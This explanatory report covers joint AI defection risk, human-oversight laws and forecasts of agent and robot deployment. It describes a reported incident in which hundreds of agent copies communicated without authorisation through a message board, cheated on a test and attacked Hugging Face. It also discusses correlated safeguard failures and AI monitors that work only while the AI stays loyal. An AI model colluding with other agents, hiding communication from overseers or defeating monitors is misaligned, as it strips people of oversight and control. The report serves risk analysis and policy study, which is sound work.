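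### How few companies supply the models

A 2025 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, put Anthropic at 40% of business use, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%, for a total of 88%.

Suppose, for illustration, that these percentages also applied to the delegated systems in an economy. Suppose too that once a company's models defect, 90% of its systems join, as happened among the message board's established users, and that people can overcome a hostile 30% of the economy's capacity.

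| Suppliers whose models defect | Joint share | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The third-largest | 19% | None |
| The largest | 36% | 83% |
| The two largest | 60% | 50% |
| All three | 79% | 38% |

A defection confined to one company's models would therefore be decisive only at very high levels of delegation, if at all. How far a defection would spread to other companies' models matters much more than whether 80% or 90% of one company's copies would join.

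The suppliers also share infrastructure. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, note that the most advanced models run through a small number of cloud providers. They regard these providers as the most reliable place to detect an AI system that has escaped control, since it must keep contacting one of them to run its model. A single compromised provider could affect several companies' models at once.

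### Whether safeguards would fail together

People can try to keep the joint share low by buying from different developers, giving systems different instructions and monitoring them separately. An agent that handles a hospital's appointments and one that pays a bank's suppliers would then have no common task and no obvious way to contact each other. The July incident gives this case some support. The two models seem to have joined at different rates, and neither had the protections OpenAI uses in its public products. OpenAI says those protections would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues also thought OpenAI's cybersecurity filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though they did not test this.

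Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give reasons to expect the opposite. They examined seven methods of making AI safe, including training on human feedback, which many developers use, and asked which of seven general problems could defeat each one. For example, a sudden jump in capability could defeat a method that works only up to a certain level, and companies may skip any method that makes their products worse. They tentatively concluded that many of these problems affect several methods, although the methods also differ notably.

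If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and the last nine add no protection. Even a modest correlation would remove most of the protection. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures came from a cause that defeated all ten at once, they would all fail together in about 1% of cases, a hundred million times as often as if they were independent.

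Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical and concerns safety methods, not whether agents would choose to join one another. A shared weakness could leave many companies' models misaligned without giving them a common plan. But common training methods might also teach them to cooperate. OpenAI believes that its agents' unauthorised communication came from training them to work in teams, and found that it became more frequent during one training run. Any company that trains agents in teams could produce the same behaviour. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

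### From one test to a whole economy

The attack by 700 agents is one event, not 700 independent observations, because nearly all the attackers were copies of one model and they read the same messages over the same few days. A second run of the test might have produced a much smaller attack or a larger one, just as Granovetter's two nearly identical crowds produced one rioter and 100. People also investigated this run because something went wrong in it, and nobody has published a count of the tests in which agents had a similar opportunity and did not take it.

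Agents across an economy would also face very different conditions from those in the test. The agents in the test had similar goals, a shared place to leave messages and, in many cases, enough computing budget to run for days. Delegated systems in different firms have different owners and tasks, and would first have to find one another. They could also lose the access they need for their work by defecting, whereas the agents in the test had little to lose. Cheating on a test is far less serious than attacking the people who depend on a system, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse.

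Other differences could make a real defection larger. The agents had to break into almost everything they used, whereas delegated systems would already have passwords and equipment. The agents also had to exchange messages to act together, but a faulty update could change every copy of a model at once without communication. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

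Researchers could better estimate the share of agents that would act together by repeating the experiment in sealed environments, with many separate groups instead of one. They could vary the mix of models, the number of copies already defecting and the seriousness of the misconduct, and give some groups a simple way to alert a person. Comparing the share of agents that joined in each group would show how much each factor matters, provided the agents did not recognise the test.

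## Laws that require human oversight and whether they limit delegation

No person approved the attack on Hugging Face. In many other settings, the law requires someone to supervise an AI system or sign off on its decisions. Whether such laws help keep a society below the threshold depends on what the supervisor has to do. If the law only requires that someone be able to stop the system, the system can do any amount of work. If someone must approve each decision, the organisation has formally delegated nothing, but that person may approve decisions so hastily that the system makes them in practice. Only a law that reserves a task for people limits AI's share of it, and few laws do that.

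### European civil law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or act as safety components in the supply of electricity and water. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and halt them, for example with a stop button. Organisations that use them must assign the oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Like the trading rule that a firm must be able to cancel all its open orders, these requirements do not limit how much work is delegated. One trained employee could oversee a system that decides 10,000 loan applications a day. A regulator might object that one is too few, because the Act calls for oversight in proportion to the risk, but the Act sets no minimum number of overseers for such a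 system.

Article 14 is stricter about identifying people at a distance by their faces or other features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities.

None of these duties applies yet. Legislators postponed them in July 2026, days before the first would have taken effect. They now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

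Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Organisations can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, usually with a right to ask for human review afterwards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed one loophole by ruling that a credit agency's score can count as the automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. But the article protects individuals, so it does not apply to software that switches power lines or orders stock.

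### California's new laws

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, which takes effect in July 2027. When an employer relies mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel records and interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate an output, the employer cannot use it, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The reviewer must do more than Article 14 requires, but the employer can still let software monitor every worker and propose every dismissal. A broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would also have covered hiring, evaluations and promotions.

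Two other laws from the same day cover health care and legal work. One bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. The other bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). The rule for lawyers comes closest to a cap on delegation because it reserves the work itself for people. It would probably stop a Californian firm from having AI write the first drafts of its briefs, a practice that reduced junior lawyers' training at the firm Anthropic interviewed.

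### Jobs that need a crew

Some older rules require a minimum number of people to be present. American airlines must have at least two pilots in the cockpit, but the autopilot does most of the flying, and pilots often steer by hand for only a few minutes around take-off and landing. The rule hardly affects the share of work that machines do. However, it keeps two people on board who know how to land, which would raise the hostile share that people could overcome (*r* in the earlier formula) if the controls still responded to them.

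The US railway regulator proposed a two-person minimum for train crews in 2016, withdrew the proposal in 2019, and in 2024 adopted a rule that requires a second crew member on most trains.

The rules for nuclear reactors come closer to capping delegation. In the United States, only licensed operators may work the controls that change a reactor's power, and one must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running, though automatic systems can shut it down. Nuclear plants produce nearly a fifth of American electricity, so this rule keeps people in charge of a function that much else depends on. For the grid as a whole, reliability standards require certified operators in the control rooms, but software does the second-by-second balancing.

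### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Europe's main law on AI oversight does not cover most coercive capacity. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires the armed forces to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

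That phrase has never had a clear definition (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). American officials have defended it as flexible. A commander who sends a drone to search an area for tanks can have exercised the required judgment without seeing the tank it attacks. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is misleading if it means that someone approves each strike, because the directive includes a procedure for approving weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Weapons with a human in the loop roughly correspond to what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

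Under the procedure, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before development, and three must approve it again before the forces field it. They approve a type of weapon, and the directive does not limit how many the forces may then buy. Some weapons do not need this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed machines or autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it does not apply to software that only passes on a general staff's orders. The history of coups suggests that such software could matter more than any single weapon.

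The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported when the 2023 version came out. The review it requires could still slow the adoption of autonomous weapons, but outsiders cannot judge by how much because the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the review to specific weapons (DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026)).

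### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risk that a quick rewrite would shorten testing or curtail commanders' judgment (Gallego, 2026). Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum calls for AI that people can control, but places accountability with the military chain of command and gives outside regulators no role.

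The same memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the forces depend on, or alter it without their approval. This removes an off switch that could help if a military model defected, but it also protects the forces if the supplier's own systems defected and tried to cut off their access. The rule could therefore raise or lower the threshold.

Anthropic had earlier set a limit that the law did not. It refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Liang reports that the Pentagon took unprecedented coercive action against the company in February and March.

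Congress may put part of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require manual controls, records of how weapons chose their targets, and a way for people to intervene. Draft text from the U.S. Senate (2026) would have operators remain able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. But the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. Legislators were still negotiating a final text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

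Since September, another Pentagon rule has required a person to review and approve AI-written changes to code that affects safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule could make it harder for a hostile AI to take over drones through their software.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. A US law of December 2024 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. A month earlier, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their joint affirmation is not legally binding, and the two governments announced no way to check compliance.

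Guidance issued with Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security barred agencies from removing people from actions critical to a nuclear decision. Trump's memorandum rescinded both about 19 months later. Replacement guidance, some of it classified, may have restored the rule. The Senate draft would prohibit AI from making any decision to launch nuclear weapons. According to Liang, the draft omits a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. The launch ban would also not stop an AI that runs early-warning systems from showing a president an attack that was not happening.

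### The United Nations talks

No treaty regulates autonomous weapons specifically. On 21 November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). In October, 163 states had voted in a General Assembly committee, where no country has a veto, for negotiations.

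The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that states had no agreed definition of these weapons. In September, states agreed on the basic elements of a definition, but it may still be hard to apply. In July, a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had directed it to the station, and its software appears to have picked out the propane tanks, according to a New York Times investigation described in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*. Whether a person chose the target depends on whether the target was the station or the tanks.

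A binding treaty would also be difficult to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors under a nuclear treaty measured the neutrons from warheads to tell apart two Russian missiles that looked identical from outside. Inspectors have no comparable instrument for AI, and a drone that needs a pilot today could choose its own targets after a software update.

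### Whether supervisors catch mistakes

Most of these rules rely on the person checking a machine to notice when it is wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick put students in a simulated cockpit with reliable instruments. Some students also had an automated aid that announced most events but missed a few. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it missed, while those without it responded to 97% of the same events.

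Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors but still miss many. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced radiologists.

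People override computers at very different rates. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, found that job-centre clerks changed fewer than 1 in 100 of the categories a computer assigned to unemployed people. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians dismissed between 49% and 96% of computerised drug safety alerts. Neither figure measures how well people supervised the systems, since the clerks may have agreed with a good system and many of the alerts were trivial.

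Some human overseers do catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though they needed a superior's permission to override. They had other information about each family, which a reviewer who sees only the machine's summary lacks.

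Better AI may weaken the case for keeping a human reviewer. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Working together tended to improve results on tasks where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. An employer could cite this as a reason to drop the reviewer, and might be right about ordinary errors. But the experiments did not test a system that was trying to deceive its reviewer.

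### One reviewer and a rising workload

Suppose an AI system decides insurance claims and gets 5% of them wrong, and one employee must approve each decision. Checking a claim properly takes her six minutes and catches 90% of errors. With less time, she catches proportionally fewer. The table applies these invented figures to a 40-hour week.

| Decisions per hour | Time for each | Wrong in a week | She catches | Get through |
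|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 30 | 2 minutes | 60 | 18 | 42 |
| 60 | 1 minute | 120 | 18 | 102 |
| 180 | 20 seconds | 360 | 18 | 342 |
| 600 | 6 seconds | 1,200 | 18 | 1,182 |

Because her time is fixed, she catches 18 errors a week however many claims arrive. Every row, even the last, satisfies a rule that a person must approve each decision. In the fourth row, she has 20 seconds per claim, which is how long Israeli officers said they often spent on a target that Lavender had proposed.

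A law requiring human approval would cap delegation if it also set a minimum time for each review. If that minimum were six minutes, AI could make at most ten decisions an hour per reviewer. Anthropic's internal agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and reviewing each one for six minutes would have taken over 600,000 full-time reviewers. No company would accept such a rule for every action, but it might be practical for a few kinds of irreversible actions.

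Another AI could send her the ten claims each hour that are most likely to be wrong. If it sorted them perfectly, at 600 claims an hour she would catch 360 errors a week instead of 18. As with other AI monitors, this works only as long as the AI stays loyal.

### Whether mandates encourage delegation

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argues that oversight rules can make matters worse, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a system that the public would otherwise reject, and when the system fails, the person who approved its output gets the blame. The Pentagon official's statement to NOTUS fits this pattern, since it places responsibility for any AI tool with the operator and the chain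 of command.

Green's survey shows what the policies assume, but it doesn't measure whether agencies with such rules adopt more AI than agencies without them. Some agencies would probably have adopted the same systems without any human check. He proposes that agencies show that human oversight of a system works before they use it. A regulator could test this in a claims office by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer finds.

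### Which rules are caps, and how long they would last

| Rule | What a person must do | Does it cap AI's share? | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to override and halt the system | No | EU amendment |
| EU data protection, Article 22 | Take a real part in serious decisions about individuals | Partly, with wide exceptions | EU amendment |
| California, dismissals | Corroborate the AI's output | No, but each case needs some human work | State law |
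| California, lawyers | Do the core legal work | Yes, for that work | State law |
| US airline crews | Be in the cockpit | No | Regulator's rule change |
| US reactor controls | Work the controls | Yes, for changes in power | Regulator's rule change |
| Directive 3000.09 | Exercise "appropriate" judgment | No | Pentagon signature |
| US nuclear policy | Act before a launch | Yes, for the launch itself | Act of Congress |
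| US–Chinese affirmation | Decide on nuclear use | Yes, if both keep to it | Either side ignoring it |

The rules that actually limit delegation cover very little of the economy, and for weapons they cover only the decision to use nuclear ones. None would stop a country from automating most of its offices, transport and conventional forces.

Legislators can also loosen these rules quickly when they want to. The European Commission proposed the delay to the AI Act in November 2025, and it became law about eight months later. Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but in 2025 Parliament changed it so that organisations can automate most of the decisions it covers if they offer safeguards. A war could speed up such changes, especially to a directive that can be changed without a vote.

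Restoring a cap on delegation would take longer than removing one. Reactor operators train for around two years before they receive a licence. If a regulator let AI work the controls and the operators found other jobs, the regulator could reinstate the old rule within months, but nobody would be qualified to carry it out.

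## Forecasts of agent and robot deployment into the 2030s

Existing caps on delegation cover little of the economy, so the level of delegation in the 2030s will depend mostly on what AI can do and how quickly companies, armies and governments let AI do it. Forecasters have paid far more attention to what AI will be able to do than to how quickly it will be deployed. Even if they correctly predict that AI will be able to run a warehouse in 2030, people might still run nearly every warehouse in 2035, because owners would first have to buy, test and insure the robots and satisfy regulators.

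### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with excellent forecasting records and 401 members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 47% chance that 2030 would best match a moderate scenario, in which AI completes coding tasks that would take a person five days. They gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people.

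Despite this, the economists expected the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year, not far above its usual rate. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected 59% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2030, down from about 63%. Some pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others expected shortages of chips and energy to slow things down.

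The 14% is the chance that the rapid scenario comes closest to what happens, which is higher than the chance that everything in it comes true. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute omitted this distinction when it reported a similar question from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and promised a correction after a reader complained. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* adds that even the panel's slowest scenario was optimistic about household robots. A Morgan Stanley analyst known for bullish forecasts did not expect a general-purpose household robot until about 2035.

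*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel's median expert expects AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030. Assisted workers may still check everything, so this is a forecast of use rather than delegation. In a later wave, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The panel defines this as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition leaves out robots, and a system could meet it before anyone had put it in charge of anything.

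### Prediction markets for jobs

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, comes closer to forecasting deployment. The table shows medians from its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* on 18 October 2026, with the middle half of the combined forecast in brackets. Job figures are changes from 2025, and between 33 and 53 people forecast each one.

| United States | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
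| Workers who use AI daily | 53% (42 to 63) | 66% (52 to 77) |
| All jobs | −0.7% (−6.0 to +3.2) | −3.3% (−12.8 to +3.5) |
| Law enforcement jobs | +0.2% (−4.7 to +6.0) | +2.1% (−6.6 to +11.5) |
| Financial specialists | −3.7% (−15.7 to +5.1) | −12.9% (−31.6 to +3.7) |
| Labourers and movers | −3.1% (−11.1 to +5.2) | −9.2% (−25.1 to +4.4) |

According to Metaculus, about 15% of workers used AI daily in May 2026. Its forecasters expect that share to more than triple in four years while total employment barely changes. If AI stops improving on benchmarks, their median forecast is that employment will fall 0.8% by 2035. The difference between this and their forecast without that assumption suggests that they expect further AI progress to remove only about one job in 40.

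Employment is an imperfect guide to delegation, because a bank could let AI make most of its loan decisions and move its staff to selling more loans. The law enforcement forecast suggests that people will still staff the police in 2035, but it doesn't cover what equipment will do part of the work.

Jobs can also outlast the need for them. Patrick Molgaard, a professional forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, notes that photo-processing employment took five years to halve after 2010, even though the work was already effectively obsolete.

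### Automated research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a mathematical model of AI progress. One of its milestones is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. This resembles Cotra's parity stage, applied to one occupation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarterly update. A few months earlier, the group had replaced an older model with one that put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor had.

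In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. In Redwood's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such forecasts.

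In October 2025 Cotra told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that she expected AI to beat the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. In Planned Obsolescence she has since guessed that AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. After that, she thinks, automating the production of AI would mainly require installing AI systems in enough places and building enough machines for them to operate.

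### Cotra and Lee on AI that needs no people

In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten, according to Planned Obsolescence. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee bases his doubts on robots he has reported on. He visited Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunches, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but the robots were still uncommon. He suspects that repairs, human help and low profit margins slowed their spread. Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix.

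Lee thinks humanoid robots have further to go. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick things up without crushing them, which is harder for robots than dancing. A human body can also work for decades, whereas a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week would not pay for itself. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years after someone builds a good prototype to produce 100 million or more reliable, affordable robots. Until then, most factories would do better with a simple robot bolted to the floor and a person who brings it parts.

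Cotra thinks that software limits humanoid robots more than hardware does. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology worked. She also thinks very capable AI might get around the limits of humanoid robots by designing microscopic machines that copy themselves.

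Lee's examples may be a poor guide to chip factories, where automation could be far more profitable than automating lunch delivery. He replied that replacing workers would not necessarily make a factory run much faster. Cotra expects the pressure to automate to come from demand for more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply.

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what would change their minds. Lee would expect AI self-sufficiency sooner if humanoid production took off, even if the robots had poor hands, because people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs. Cotra would expect it later if general-purpose robots stopped improving. Neither forecast gives a date when a joint AI defection would become irreversible, because AI systems might take and keep power while they still needed people.

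### How many robots factories could build

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. If that trend continued, output would reach about 75 million in 2031. They don't trust this figure, because most buyers so far want humanoids for research or publicity.

Denain and Rivière also estimated how many humanoids factories could make if the robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing production of reducers would support about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible if suppliers expand aggressively.

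Ten million robots would equal a tiny fraction of the world's workforce of more than three billion, but far fewer people than that sustain AI. Cotra guessed tens of millions. If the number is 30 million and each robot replaces one person, factories making 10 million robots a year would need three years to build enough, and factories making 1.5 million a year would need 20. These two cases are about as far apart as Cotra's and Lee's forecasts. Both cases assume that the robots work as well as people, go only to the AI industry and never wear out.

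Forecasts from firms with something to sell vary even more. *MetaTrend Robotics* (2024), an industry report, lists estimates of the potential robot market from $38 billion (Goldman Sachs) to $24 trillion (Ark Invest), a more than 600-fold difference. It also quotes the investor Vinod Khosla, who suggested there could be a billion two-legged robots by 2040. ABI Research, which sells market reports, expects nearly 13 million robots of all kinds in circulation by 2030. That figure must exclude robot vacuums, since Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuums, in 2025 alone.

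Surveys of buyers can also make adoption look closer than it is. The consulting firm Forrester found that 69% of managers responsible for automation were adopting or planning to adopt humanoids, according to FutureFive Australia. Only about 16,000 humanoids were made in 2025, so most of those managers must have been planning rather than already adopting. RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* (2025) also comes from market researchers but is more cautious. It estimates the potential market at 25 million humanoids a year but forecasts limited uptake through 2032.

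Sources with less commercial interest also disagree. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) lists cost, energy use, safety and the quality of training data as obstacles to widespread use. But Metaculus forecasters have become more optimistic about price. In July 2026 they gave a 74% chance, up from 45% in October 2025, that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*).

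The professional forecasters in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* are divided on whether warehouses would then buy the robots. Nathan Metzger thinks several companies will almost certainly sell competent robot warehouse workers before 2030. Yann Riviere points out that replacing seven million workers would take a very large number of robots.

### Armies, power grids, freight and finance

None of the forecasts above estimates how much of an army, power grid, freight network or payment system AI will run without human approval.

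- **Military forces.** Ukraine's plan for AI guidance in about half of its 2025 drone purchases comes closest to a government target for delegated force, but it covered steering rather than choosing targets.
- **Power grids.** LEAP's median expert expects AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030. That is a forecast of demand, and operators could supply the power without letting AI control the grid.
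- **Freight.** The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) expects driverless vehicles to spread gradually because of technical, operational and regulatory obstacles. It does not follow that people will drive the remaining lorries unaided.
- **Finance.** Metaculus forecasts the number of financial specialists, but trading shows that machines can place most orders while people keep many of the jobs.

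### How earlier forecasts turned out

In an AI Digest survey at the start of 2025, 421 people predicted AI progress for the year. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, which is sooner than most experts expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
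|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Of these measures, only revenue reflects adoption, and even this optimistic group predicted barely half the actual figure. Cotra, who came third in the survey, later said that her forecast of METR's time horizons for 2026 had been too low. The forecast by LEAP's experts may also have been too low. In spring 2026 they expected AI to be able to complete tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

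Forecasts about physical work and whole professions have often predicted change too early. The World Economic Forum notes that forecasters initially expected driverless vehicles to be in mass use in the 2020s. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said it was completely obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, but the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has since grown by 55%, according to Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*. Hinton's prediction was about ability, and AI can now match radiologists on some tasks, but hospitals still employ radiologists to do the rest and to take responsibility for the result.

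This record gives some reason to expect that agents will spread through software faster than most experts think, and that robots will spread more slowly than their makers claim. But the sample is small and includes no forecast of how often people would let AI act without approval.

### Extending the Census figures to 2035

The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to August 2026, according to the Census Bureau. The trend may not continue, but extrapolating it shows how much a forecast depends on the method.

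If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will gain 54 points by August 2035 and reach 76%. If it instead grows at a constant percentage rate, multiplying by 22/18 (about 1.22) every eight months, it will pass 100% in 2031, which is impossible.

An S-shaped curve avoids this problem by slowing down as fewer firms are left to convert. The usual version multiplies the ratio of users to non-users by a constant. That ratio went from 18/82 to 22/78, a rise of about 28.5%. If *p* is the share of firms using AI after *n* further periods of eight months, then

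*p* / (1 − *p*) = (22/78) × 1.285ⁿ

August 2035 is 13.5 periods away, which gives about 8.3 firms using AI for each firm that doesn't, or 89% of firms. This version assumes that every firm will eventually use AI, while the last row assumes that only half ever will.

| Method | August 2030 | August 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 46% | 76% |
| Constant growth | 73% | 330% |
| S-curve, all firms eventually | 56% | 89% |
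| S-curve, half of firms eventually | 43% | 49% |

The forecast depends as much on the choice of data as on the choice of curve. The bureau's reading for early October 2026 was 24.6%, compared with about 23% on the straight line. A straight line from November 2025's 17.3% to that reading would reach 95% by August 2035, 19 points higher than the first line.

None of these results measures delegation. Suppose all firms are the same size and 76% of them use AI in 2035. If those firms let AI do 5% of their work without approval, it does about 4% of all work that way, and if they let it do 60%, about 46%. Replacing the straight line with the higher S-curve would raise the second figure only to 53%. The total therefore depends mostly on how much work these firms delegate. Delegation could also keep growing after every firm had started using AI and the survey's figure had reached 100%.

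Cotra told Wiblin that she would like AI companies to publish the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. That share would rise as people stopped checking the work, so extrapolating its trend would give a forecast of delegation, although only for programming at a few companies.
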